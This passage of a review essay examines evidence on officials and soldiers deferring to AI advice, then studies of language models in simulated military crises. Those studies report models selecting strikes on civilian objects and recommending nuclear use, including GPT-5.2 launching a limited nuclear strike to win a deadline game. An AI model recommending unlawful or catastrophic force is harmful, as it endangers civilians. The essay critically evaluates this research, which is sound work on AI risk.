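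These are the best results, not the average, and the reviewers may not resemble court staff. An earlier version of the research, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), describes a controlled study with 66 law students, who had more time and resources than a court clerk would.

Worledge and colleagues also audited 188 debt cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had already granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects so serious that the court should not have granted judgment, and 32% had errors that needed correcting first. A tool that makes mistakes can still improve decisions when ordinary review misses this many errors.

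Whether a generative tool helps can also depend on the task. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), a field experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland, compared staff with and without such a tool on two kinds of task, finding information in complex documents and analysing data. On the document task, quality was 17% higher and speed 34% higher with the tool. On the data task, staff with the tool scored about 12% lower on quality, with no significant difference in time. The researchers warn against using the tool's outputs verbatim. The SNAP experiment shows that a gain like the one on documents can occur even when some staff copy wrong answers.

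### The British asylum pilots

Government evaluations show how an AI tool performs in a real office, but they rarely show what staff do when the tool is wrong. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, piloted two generative tools between May and December 2024 and reported on them in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of an asylum seeker's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises the ministry's information about conditions in the applicant's country.

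| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |
| Confidence in the output | 23% not fully confident | 79% confident, 5% not confident |

Technical specialists read every case summary before a decision-maker saw it, and removed from the pilot the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Assessors then reviewed a sample of decisions and upheld a similar proportion of those made with and without the tool, so the Home Office concluded that the summaries had not affected the quality of decisions.

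That conclusion applies only to summaries that specialists had already checked. Decision-makers never received the summaries that specialists had found to be faulty, so the pilot could not measure over-reliance by recording how many of those they noticed. Instead, the Home Office interviewed 11 users, and none thought that a summary had influenced their decision. That is weak evidence, because someone misled by a summary might not know it.

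The survey of users also had only 26 responses, so the 23% who were not fully confident in the summaries amount to six people. Some users complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each piece of information came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. Without them, a user who doubts a sentence has to search the transcript for it, which uses up some of the time saved.

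At the pilot's rates, 1,000 summaries would save the ministry about 383 hours, but 90 of them would be faulty. If specialists kept checking every summary, the saving would disappear if checks averaged more than 23 minutes. If specialists stopped checking, decision-makers would have to find the faults themselves, and the pilot did not test how well they do that.

A missing fact could matter a great deal in an asylum claim. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, both tools write new text for the decision-maker rather than just organising the sources. The Home Office replies that neither tool can decide a claim and that users of the search tool must still open the full policy document. Whether staff follow this rule when they are busy would have to be measured.

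The ministry has since expanded the programme. The minister Alex Norris told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum* (2025), that every asylum decision-maker had access to the search tool by November 2025 and that a full rollout of the summaries was due in the new year. In March 2026 he was still citing the time savings from the 2024 pilots. When an MP asked the following month how the ministry was monitoring early use, he answered in part that decision-makers could not use the summarisation tool to decide a claim.

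The Home Office's own evaluation recommended continuous monitoring and a full evaluation after deployment. In *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), Open Rights Group calls for published findings, independent review and detailed guidance for caseworkers. The group opposes the way the ministry has used these tools, but its request is reasonable whatever one thinks of the tools. A useful follow-up would report how many faulty summaries reached decision-makers and how many of those they caught.

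### Time saved, according to the user

British ministers hope that AI will save tens of billions of pounds, as Bowie (2026) notes in *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* Time saved is therefore an obvious thing to measure. In late 2024 the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, a generative assistant built into office software. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day.

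Users who report a time saving have to imagine how long the same work would have taken without the assistant. Staff in the asylum pilots also recorded their own times, but they included people with and without the tools, so the Home Office could compare two sets of actual cases. It also had specialists check the summaries. A reported saving of 26 minutes a day does not measure accuracy. An official who saved that time by no longer checking a document would report the same figure as one who saved it by avoiding needless typing.

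Surveys can show which staff use generative AI, what they worry about and whether they know the rules. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public-sector workers in several countries, found that frontline staff used generative AI at least as much as others but knew less about the rules for it. Individual workers, rather than their employers, had introduced much of the use, which matters because an agency cannot design a review step for a tool it does not know its staff are using.

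The same survey found that 75% of users were optimistic about AI in their field, compared with under 40% of non-users. Using AI may have made people more optimistic, or optimistic people may have been quicker to try it. The researchers recruited participants through the online platform Prolific and did not weight the sample, so it may over-represent people comfortable with digital tools.

Civil servants interviewed for a European Commission report valued generative AI as an assistant but worried about relying on it too much and losing their skills. In UNSW BusinessThink's *GenAI opportunities and risks for the Australian public service*, some public servants considered the technology unsuitable for policy work, partly because it hallucinates. Such worries may make people more careful, but they do not help them identify which summaries contain mistakes. The caseworkers in Los Angeles rejected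 plenty of suggestions, many of them correct.

### Compared with a human adviser

The available evidence does not show that officials defer more to AI than to equivalent human advice. The best test is Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiment with 1,345 civil servants, but it used a predictive score rather than a language model. The studies led by Gosciak, Magesh and Worledge each compared people who had a language model with people who had no adviser, so they cannot show whether a wrong answer from a human would have been just as persuasive.

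Officials may defer more to a language model than to a colleague because they can't judge its reliability from its fluent prose, whereas they can ask a colleague how sure they are and usually know whether that colleague is careful. But they could also defer less, since they have heard many warnings about hallucination and few about their colleagues' errors. A direct test would give officials the same flawed case summary, tell half that a colleague wrote it and half that AI did, and count how many in each group found the flaw.

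How much officials defer seems to depend more on their working conditions than on whether the adviser is a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The hotline staff could check a bad score against separate information, while the caseworkers had only their memory and did much worse when the chatbot misled them. An asylum decision-maker can check a summary against the whole transcript, but this is slow if the summary has no references.

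## Do soldiers and officers defer to AI advice?

A missile crew may have only seconds to decide whether to believe its software, whereas an asylum official who doubts a summary can check the transcript. Trusting the software and ignoring it can both kill people. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. In 2003 two accidents with the American Patriot missile system killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to an error in an automated decision aid and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

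In four more recent studies, military personnel responded to AI advice or said what would make them trust it. Two of the studies compared AI with a human adviser, and neither found that people deferred more to the AI. The four studies used a simulated aircraft identifier, a replica of a targeting system, labels on a video feed and descriptions of hypothetical systems, and none tested a language model.

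### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn first surveyed the general public, with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, for a total of 9,000. Participants had to use the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

After five practice aircraft with feedback, each participant had to identify ten more, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. The first five of these were easier. In some of the harder rounds, the picture completely hid one of the three features, so nobody could be sure of the answer. In most rounds, participants gave a first answer, received a recommendation and could then keep or change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the survey described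 as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The advice was right in half of the conditions and wrong in the other half.

Participants in this design answer both before and after seeing the AI's advice, which is a strength because deference can be detected only when the advice changes someone's answer. If a participant calls a plane hostile and the AI then agrees, we can't tell from the final answer whether the participant would defer to the AI.

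The main finding was that people with the least AI background were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little more tended to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners know enough to feel confident but too little to see their mistakes. Reliance also varied with the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be.

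If the curve is right, a short introduction to AI could make a wary officer overconfident. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in AI experience, rather than giving people experience and observing how their behaviour changed. Those people may also have differed in education, occupation or interest in technology.

The top of the curve is also less certain than the sample size suggests. The background score combined experience, familiarity and knowledge, but knowledge counted for only a fifth, so the score depended mostly on what people reported about themselves, such as whether they could program or had used a translation app. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the knowledge questions correctly, so few of those with high scores can have been experts.

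Horowitz and Kahn justified using members of the public as participants by arguing that junior personnel do this kind of identification and that there was no reason to expect them to differ from anyone else. The next study gave the same task to future officers and found that they differed from the public.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains army officers. They invited 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

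| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| People | 236 | 702 |
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Where | One US academy | Nine countries |
| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Average practice score | 77% | 52% |
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% (20 trials) | 9.0% (143 trials) |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% (229 trials) | 45.1% (718 trials) |
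| Adjusted chance of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The adjusted figures in the last row are higher because they come from a regression that uses only trials with wrong advice, while the 3.9% is a share of all the trials counted, including those in which the AI was right. If half the advice was wrong, the cadets' 20 errors came from about 258 trials (8%) and the public's 143 errors from about 796 (18%), so the statistical adjustment itself changed little. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

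The figures for rejecting correct advice are much harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues say they looked at trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but the totals seem too large for that. The 702 members of the public completed 3,510 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45% of all rounds. At that rate, about 1,580 of the easier rounds would have included advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer, which is close to the 1,592 trials counted. The same calculation for the cadets gives 519, against 516 counted.

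The totals therefore appear to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who correctly called a plane friendly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The high number of rejections also suggests this. If half the advice was correct, 229 rejections in about 258 trials would mean that cadets rejected 89% of the correct advice. But cadets who got 77% of the practice planes right would already have agreed with most of it.

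Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups discounted correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. These counts do not reliably support that conclusion. Some cadets surely rejected good advice, but the share was probably much lower than 44%.

The finding on wrong advice is more reliable, because people could switch from a right answer to a wrong one only if the AI had contradicted them. If first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate as during practice, cadets gave up a correct answer about 10% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted it, and the public about 35%. These estimates are rough, since people had less time than during practice, but they suggest that the gap between cadets and the public is wider than published.

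### Did training make the difference?

That gap may have arisen because cadets were better at recognising aircraft, or paid more attention to the instructions, rather than because they were more sceptical of AI. There were only two possible answers, so the public's practice score of 52% was barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing on average by switching to another guess, and may gain if the adviser has been tested. Cadets, however, could often see for themselves that the advice was wrong.

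The cadets still made fewer errors after the regression adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and beliefs about AI. However, a practice score based on five planes is a crude measure of skill, because a good observer can miss two and a lucky guesser can get four right. Part of the difference in skill therefore probably remains after the adjustment.

Another problem is that the public took the survey in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the cadets took it in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person would still be a beginner with AI. But they accept that the cadets' stronger AI background came partly from wider exposure to AI tools since 2022. If exposure changes how people treat advice, as Horowitz and Kahn's curve implies, a new public sample might behave differently too. Repeating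 the survey with young civilians would settle this fairly cheaply.

West Point teaches its cadets about working with AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this probably helped, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The study had no group of untrained cadets, and West Point students differ from other young people even before their first class, because the academy selects them and they choose a military career. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) therefore goes further than the evidence. The article also introduces the study by discussing people's willingness to accept a chatbot's wrong answers, but the cadets never used a chatbot. They read a line of text saying that an algorithm or an analyst had identified the plane as friendly or hostile.

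Cadets changed their answers about as often on advice from a human analyst as on advice from an AI, which matches the Dutch experiments on civil servants. The description of the adviser mattered more than whether it was a human or an AI. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested as when it described the adviser as still undergoing testing.

Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Asking whether a system has been tested is sensible, but the experiment gave right and wrong advice under both descriptions, so the cadets could not use the description to judge how accurate the advice would be. They were responding to a claim about testing, which helps in practice only when the claim is true, so a unit that receives an exaggerated account of a product's testing could rely on the product too much.

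The experiment measured only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. In the rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so the results cannot show whether cadets would miss a threat because a system had failed to flag it.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

A cadet who misidentifies a drawing of a plane faces no consequences. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* by Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler, tested decisions closer to those that worry critics of military AI. According to its abstract, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), the researchers reconstructed the interface and functions of an AI system used in military targeting. They tested its effect on combat decisions in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli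 military personnel. The abstract describes a system that recommends targets, not one that holds a conversation.

The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a project on whether people would defer more to intelligence from an AI because it seems objective, or less because they worry about its limits and about who is accountable.

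Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that study participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The difference was especially clear when the strike was likely to cause a lot of civilian harm, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. His account does not include the approval rates.

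Those rates matter because people can be averse to AI and still approve too many of its recommendations. Suppose officers approve 90 of every 100 strikes that human analysts recommend and 85 of every 100 that an AI recommends, and that 30 of each 100 recommendations are wrong. The comparison would show algorithm aversion, yet even if every AI-recommended strike the officers refused was a wrong one, they would still have approved 15 of the AI's 30 wrong recommendations. Comparing two advisers can show which one people prefer, but measuring over-reliance requires knowing which recommendations were wrong.

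The effect of civilian harm fits with people checking more carefully when a mistake would be more serious. That alone would make officers warier of both the AI and the human analysts, but the AI lost more support, perhaps because an officer can question an analyst and expects the analyst to share responsibility for a mistake. This would also explain why extra detail closed the gap, since it answers some of the questions an officer would have asked a colleague. The study does not establish that this was the reason.

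According to the abstract, the added explanation led to more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations. Higher approval alone would not show this, because a bad target can come with a convincing explanation. Explanations work as a safeguard only if they make officers better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

Approval may also depend on who is deciding. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, approval was higher among men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary. The comment is a second-hand account of the article's tables, but it suggests a form of selective adherence that a comparison between AI and human advice could miss, because an officer who wants to strike may welcome a recommendation to do so from either source.

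### Labels on a gunner's screen

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested a system that labels objects in a video. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy took part. Each played a gunner controlling a remote weapon and protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared in each.

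The rules of engagement required positive identification of hostile intent. In one set of clips, a person came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera. In the other, a person walked past carrying a gun or a phone. Some clips had no labels, while others had correct or incorrect labels like those image-recognition software produces.

Neither the presence nor the accuracy of labels had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes. The researchers had also warned them that labels could be wrong, which may have persuaded some to ignore the labels altogether.

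Ignoring the labels protected the trainees from the wrong ones, but it may also have deprived them of useful help. If the published estimates for the clearer version of the cabin clips come from a standard logistic model, they imply that trainees were right about 93% of the time when the person held a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the person held a camera, which means that most of them shot the person with the camera. A correct label should have helped in the camera clips.

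With 81 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. For the clearer cabin clips, the estimated difference associated with correct labels was zero, but the margin of error included noticeable effects in either direction. Dobos and colleagues warn against concluding that such labels would have no effect in battle.

The Australian result is weak evidence about officers who approve targets from a list or people who read generated summaries. The gunners could look at the person on the screen, but these officers and readers may see only what the system supplies.

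### What officers say they would trust

Senior officers are hard to recruit for experiments, and their decisions are harder to score than whether someone identified a plane correctly. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) instead asked what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges using a conjoint experiment, which presents hypothetical systems that differ in several features at once to estimate how much each feature affects people's answers.

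The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise and when humans kept some control. They also weighed the harm to civilians and soldiers against the mission's chance of success. Oversight, particularly by international bodies, increased their trust. Lushenko argues that these conditions contradict earlier claims that service members defer to machines uncritically.

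The survey results show that the officers placed conditions on their trust in AI. Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. However, survey respondents say what they would do before they have any output to judge. An officer might sincerely prefer a precise system under human control and still miss a mistake in its twentieth report of the day.

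The preference for human control could lead officers to trust a system more because someone reviews its output, even if the reviewer has too little time to find errors and so makes the output no more accurate. Lushenko's survey did not test this.

Brookings' *Trust but verify* cites a 2017 study by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald that found a similar concern with risk. Soldiers trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when troops on the ground were under fire. Drone operators in particular disputed the findings. The study was about remotely flown aircraft, not AI advice, so it is better evidence of general caution about new technology than of algorithm aversion.

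### Survey experiments and real operations

Legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that cognitive bias, system errors and speed can distort human oversight of targeting. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 also warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

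Shereshevsky objects that writers often assert automation bias in targeting without behavioural evidence, and that repetition has brought the claim close to conventional wisdom. He is right that a plausible mechanism does not show how often the bias occurs. His own experiment gives reason to doubt that soldiers automatically prefer a machine's advice, but it cannot rule out rubber-stamping in a real headquarters, where working conditions are very different.

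Repetition may be the most important difference. The cadets identified ten planes in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian trainees watched 12 clips. Shereshevsky gives the example of an AI system that generates 50 targets a day, while a human process might identify 100 in a year. An officer who spent 20 minutes on each target would need almost 17 hours to review one day's list. Whatever the officer thought of AI, they would have to hurry, share the work or leave some targets unexamined.

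Experience of a reliable system could also make officers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the aircraft experiment, the advice was wrong in half the conditions, and participants got no feedback after the practice rounds. Like the puzzle and film experiments, it therefore provides little evidence about a system that is nearly always right.

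The effects of rank and fatigue are harder to predict. A tired officer may accept a recommendation to save effort, but may also refuse to authorise a strike when there is no time to examine it. Lushenko notes that leaders set norms that affect whether subordinates adopt AI. A junior officer whose commander has praised a system could find it awkward to keep rejecting its advice, while one who expects to be blamed for civilian deaths might reject too much of it. None of these studies put participants in a working chain of command.

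Reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that marked suspected militants as potential targets, show why behaviour alone may not reveal bias. Common Dreams relays testimony that officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and spent only seconds verifying a target. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports the military's position that trained people make the targeting decisions. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

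Even if the checks were that short, they would not prove that individual officers were biased towards the machine. An officer with orders to adopt a list and check one detail may be following those orders exactly. In that case, the commanders who set the procedure would have accepted the risk. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about procedures that include instructions to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and suggest studying them with teams in a laboratory. Surveys that test one person at a time would miss this kind of over-reliance, even if they used a very realistic screen.

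## What do language models recommend in simulated crises?

An officer who defers to a language model takes on its tendencies. Suppose an officer deciding alone would choose the most forceful option in 10% of crises, and a model recommends it in 30%. If the officer follows the model half the time, they will choose that option in 20% of crises. A headquarters usually has several human advisers, whose own tendencies may differ. If they all consult the same model, they may all pick up the same tendencies.

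Researchers look for these tendencies by having models play through simulated crises. The results are evidence of how models behave, not of how much people defer to them, because the simulations included no commander who could accept or reject the advice.

### Experts and simulated experts in the Taiwan Strait

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 107 national security experts with two early language models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The experts formed 21 teams and advised the president in a fictional crisis in which Chinese militia vessels confront an American carrier group near Taiwan. Each model simulated a whole team, including its discussion, in the same crisis.

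The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. Teams first recommended when the carrier group could open fire and how it should use a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that the president had used the weapon and that a misfire had caused Chinese casualties, and they planned a response.

For 13 of the 21 actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the human teams chose them. For GPT-4, this was true of 8 actions. With only 21 human teams, the comparison could have missed fairly large differences, so these counts may overstate the agreement.

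Both models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but also more likely to use the AI weapon. GPT-3.5 tended to let it fire automatically, while GPT-4 tended to let it select targets only. An extended version of *Human vs. Machine* (2024), with 214 experts in 48 teams, no longer lists GPT-3.5 as more likely than humans to choose automatic fire, which suggests that the earlier finding depended on its small human sample.

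Instructions changed what the models chose. Lamparth and colleagues compared simulations with and without the president's orders, which were to protect American service members first, then limit damage to the carrier group, then avoid escalating the crisis. With the orders, GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often. GPT-4 did not fire more often, but it chose each of two hold-fire options 24 percentage points less often.

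Both models arguably followed their orders, since protecting American lives ranked above avoiding escalation. But a commander who adds "avoid escalation" to a prompt might not expect the model to become more likely to shoot. The human teams always received the orders, so the experiment cannot show whether adding them would have affected experts in the same way.

The simulated discussions were also poor. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model that the players had to discuss their options. A planning staff is useful partly because its members disagree. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no statistically significant difference to the team's choices.

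Simulating a discussion made the models' choices more aggressive, and so closer to those of the human teams. However, the measure of aggression is crude. It classes 12 of the 14 options in the second move as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence, which a cautious team might well choose. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare players.

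### Choosing targets

Many crisis decisions have no correct answer, but the law of war prohibits some options. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. Drinkall (2025) used this rule in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* to assess GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 in 90 simulated crises across three regions. The models acted for the countries involved and chose from a fixed list of actions over several turns.

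All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Drinkall also scored the civilian casualties that the models would accept, with averages of 28.4 for LLaMA 3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini 2.5. An armed force's choice between these models would therefore affect how much civilian harm its software tends to propose.

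A separate measure, the dual-use target rate, covers sites with both civilian and military uses, such as a power station that supplies a city and an air base. An attack on such a site may be lawful, so a high rate is a reason to examine the model's choices but does not by itself show a breach of the law.

The average casualty score rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, so a developer who tested only the opening move would underestimate the harm. The increase does not show that the models became more reckless than people would have been, since human commanders might also accept more harm as a crisis worsens.

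The models were ordinary commercial versions, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. A military system could block recommendations to strike listed civilian sites before anyone saw them. But a military could not safely assume that a general-purpose model would respect the law of war without such a block.

### Nuclear crises with a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could be different. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities.

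Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, or 20 of 21. That figure appears to count every choice at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, including two options that only threaten to attack cities. He says that models made such threats three times when neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon. If the figure includes those threats, at least 17 of the 21 games (81%) involved an actual strike.

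All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a random accident built into the simulation escalated it to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline.

| GPT-5.2 | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
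|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached the level of nuclear use | 17% | 100% |
| Median of its highest action in each game (limited nuclear strike = 450, all-out nuclear war = 1,000) | 175 | 900 |
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

In one game, two countries competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. Its reasoning was that it would certainly lose without a nuclear strike, so it launched a limited one and won. The model was passive in the open-ended games, so a tester who had seen only those would not have judged it dangerous.

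The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. The open-ended games concerned alliances and shifts of power between states. In two of the four scenarios with deadlines, the player's country or government faced destruction. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate them.

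The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won the game. A concession widened the gap in the opponent's favour. Threats to destroy cities counted in full only after either side had used a nuclear weapon. The models did not see the numerical values, but they saw the results of every earlier turn and could learn from them.

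Some of the prompts also encouraged escalation. One said that the side striking first would probably survive and dominate, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that launched a nuclear attack in that scenario was partly doing what the prompt described as necessary.

The results of Payne's tournament are good evidence that these models will recommend using nuclear weapons when a scenario rewards it. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrains human leaders, which may be true, but the tournament had no human players for comparison. Officers playing for territory under the same rules might also have used nuclear weapons freely, since nobody would have died. The results are therefore much weaker evidence that the models are more willing than people to recommend nuclear use.

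### The same question, asked five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected far more data on simpler decisions. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The team varied the country being advised and some of the wording, then ran every version five times on each of eight American and Chinese models, producing about 380,000 answers.

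In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Almost all of those GLM answers recommended threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

The 1.9% figure is the rate of nuclear use per decision, whereas the figure for Payne's study is the share of games with any nuclear use, which was nearly all of them. His games averaged about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include at least one strike. The remaining gap could come from differences in models, deadlines or scoring, and from each side reacting to the other. A tendency that looks negligible in a single answer can become serious when staff consult a model repeatedly through a long crisis.

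Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often gave inconsistent answers. They gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, although nothing but the order of the options changed. The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness in the answers. A more predictable setting would probably increase consistency, but the model could then give the same bad recommendation every time.

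Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when added sentences described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. In earlier research that Jensen and colleagues cite, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese than in English. Different countries may have good reasons to act differently, but the language a model reasons in should not determine whether it recommends using a nuclear weapon.

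Scale AI, which co-produced the benchmark, also builds language-model planning tools for the American military and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The team has released its scenarios and the models' answers, so others can check the results.

### From a simulation to a headquarters

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model is therefore more likely to influence such a decision by summarising intelligence or drafting the options than by choosing one. These simulations mostly tested which option a model would choose, but a model that picks a moderate option from a list might still draft a poor list, for instance by leaving out negotiation.

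A fixed menu can also distort the results in the other direction, because a model that would have asked for more intelligence or a day's delay must choose something else if the menu does not offer it. Jensen and colleagues recommend checking for this and reran some of their prompts with "None of the above" as an option. Payne's menu was much longer and included many ways to back down, so a lack of peaceful options cannot explain why his models never made a concession.

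Real commanders also hear from lawyers, intelligence officers and allies. These advisers might reject a model's proposal to bomb a civilian site, or they might spend their limited time correcting details without questioning the plan itself. None of the simulations included such advisers, so the results don't measure how often a headquarters would carry out the unlawful strikes a model proposes.

These results also go out of date quickly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved differently in the same crisis, so there is little reason to assume that a new model will behave like its predecessor. Payne expected newer versions to soon replace the models he tested. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for fielding new models leaves little time to repeat tests like his. The methods may be more useful than the rankings, because a military can rerun the same scenarios on each model before deploying it.

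The lack of a correct answer is harder to fix. Evaluators could judge models by their agreement with experts, but experts can be wrong, and the 21 human teams did not all choose the same actions. Evaluators can still identify failures without knowing the best choice. For example, a recommendation to attack a protected civilian site fails on legal grounds, and a model that gives opposite answers to the same question is unreliable whichever answer is better.

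### Can models improve military planning?

A model with poor judgement about when to use force might still help staff plan. Lamparth and colleagues point out that wargames with human players are expensive and rare, while models can play thousands, which would let planners test more ways to deter an opponent or avoid accidental escalation. They also cite research in which language-model assistants improved people's forecasts.

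Drinkall describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project already under way to draft operations plans and test them in automated wargames, initially for the American commands covering Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The description covers what the system is meant to do and doesn't show whether its plans are good.

Payne's games offer some evidence on one planning task, predicting an opponent's next move. Claude's forecasts fell within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66% of the time. But by that measure, a forecast of limited border incursions (50) would count as correct whether the opponent withdrew to its starting positions (0) or launched an all-out conventional war (100). The opponents were also language models, which may be easier for a model to predict than human leaders are. And the forecasts sometimes failed when they mattered most, as when Claude and Gemini took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint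 as a sign that it would not escalate.

None of these studies compared plans made with a model to plans made without one. A staff exercise could do so by giving both groups the same scenario and time limit, and having experienced officers grade the plans without knowing who had used the model. The planners' own opinions would not be enough, because officials in the Colorado trial liked their AI tool but did no better with it. The exercise should also include model-written drafts with a known flaw, such as a supply route that cannot carry the planned traffic, to check whether a staff that finishes sooner has also stopped looking for mistakes.

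## What has happened when officials relied on generated text?

Unlike the organisers of a staff exercise, who know which flaw they planted, officials doing real work don't know in advance where generated text is wrong. An error may be found only because an outsider happens to check the text. The fullest official account of such a failure concerns West Midlands Police, the force responsible for Birmingham.

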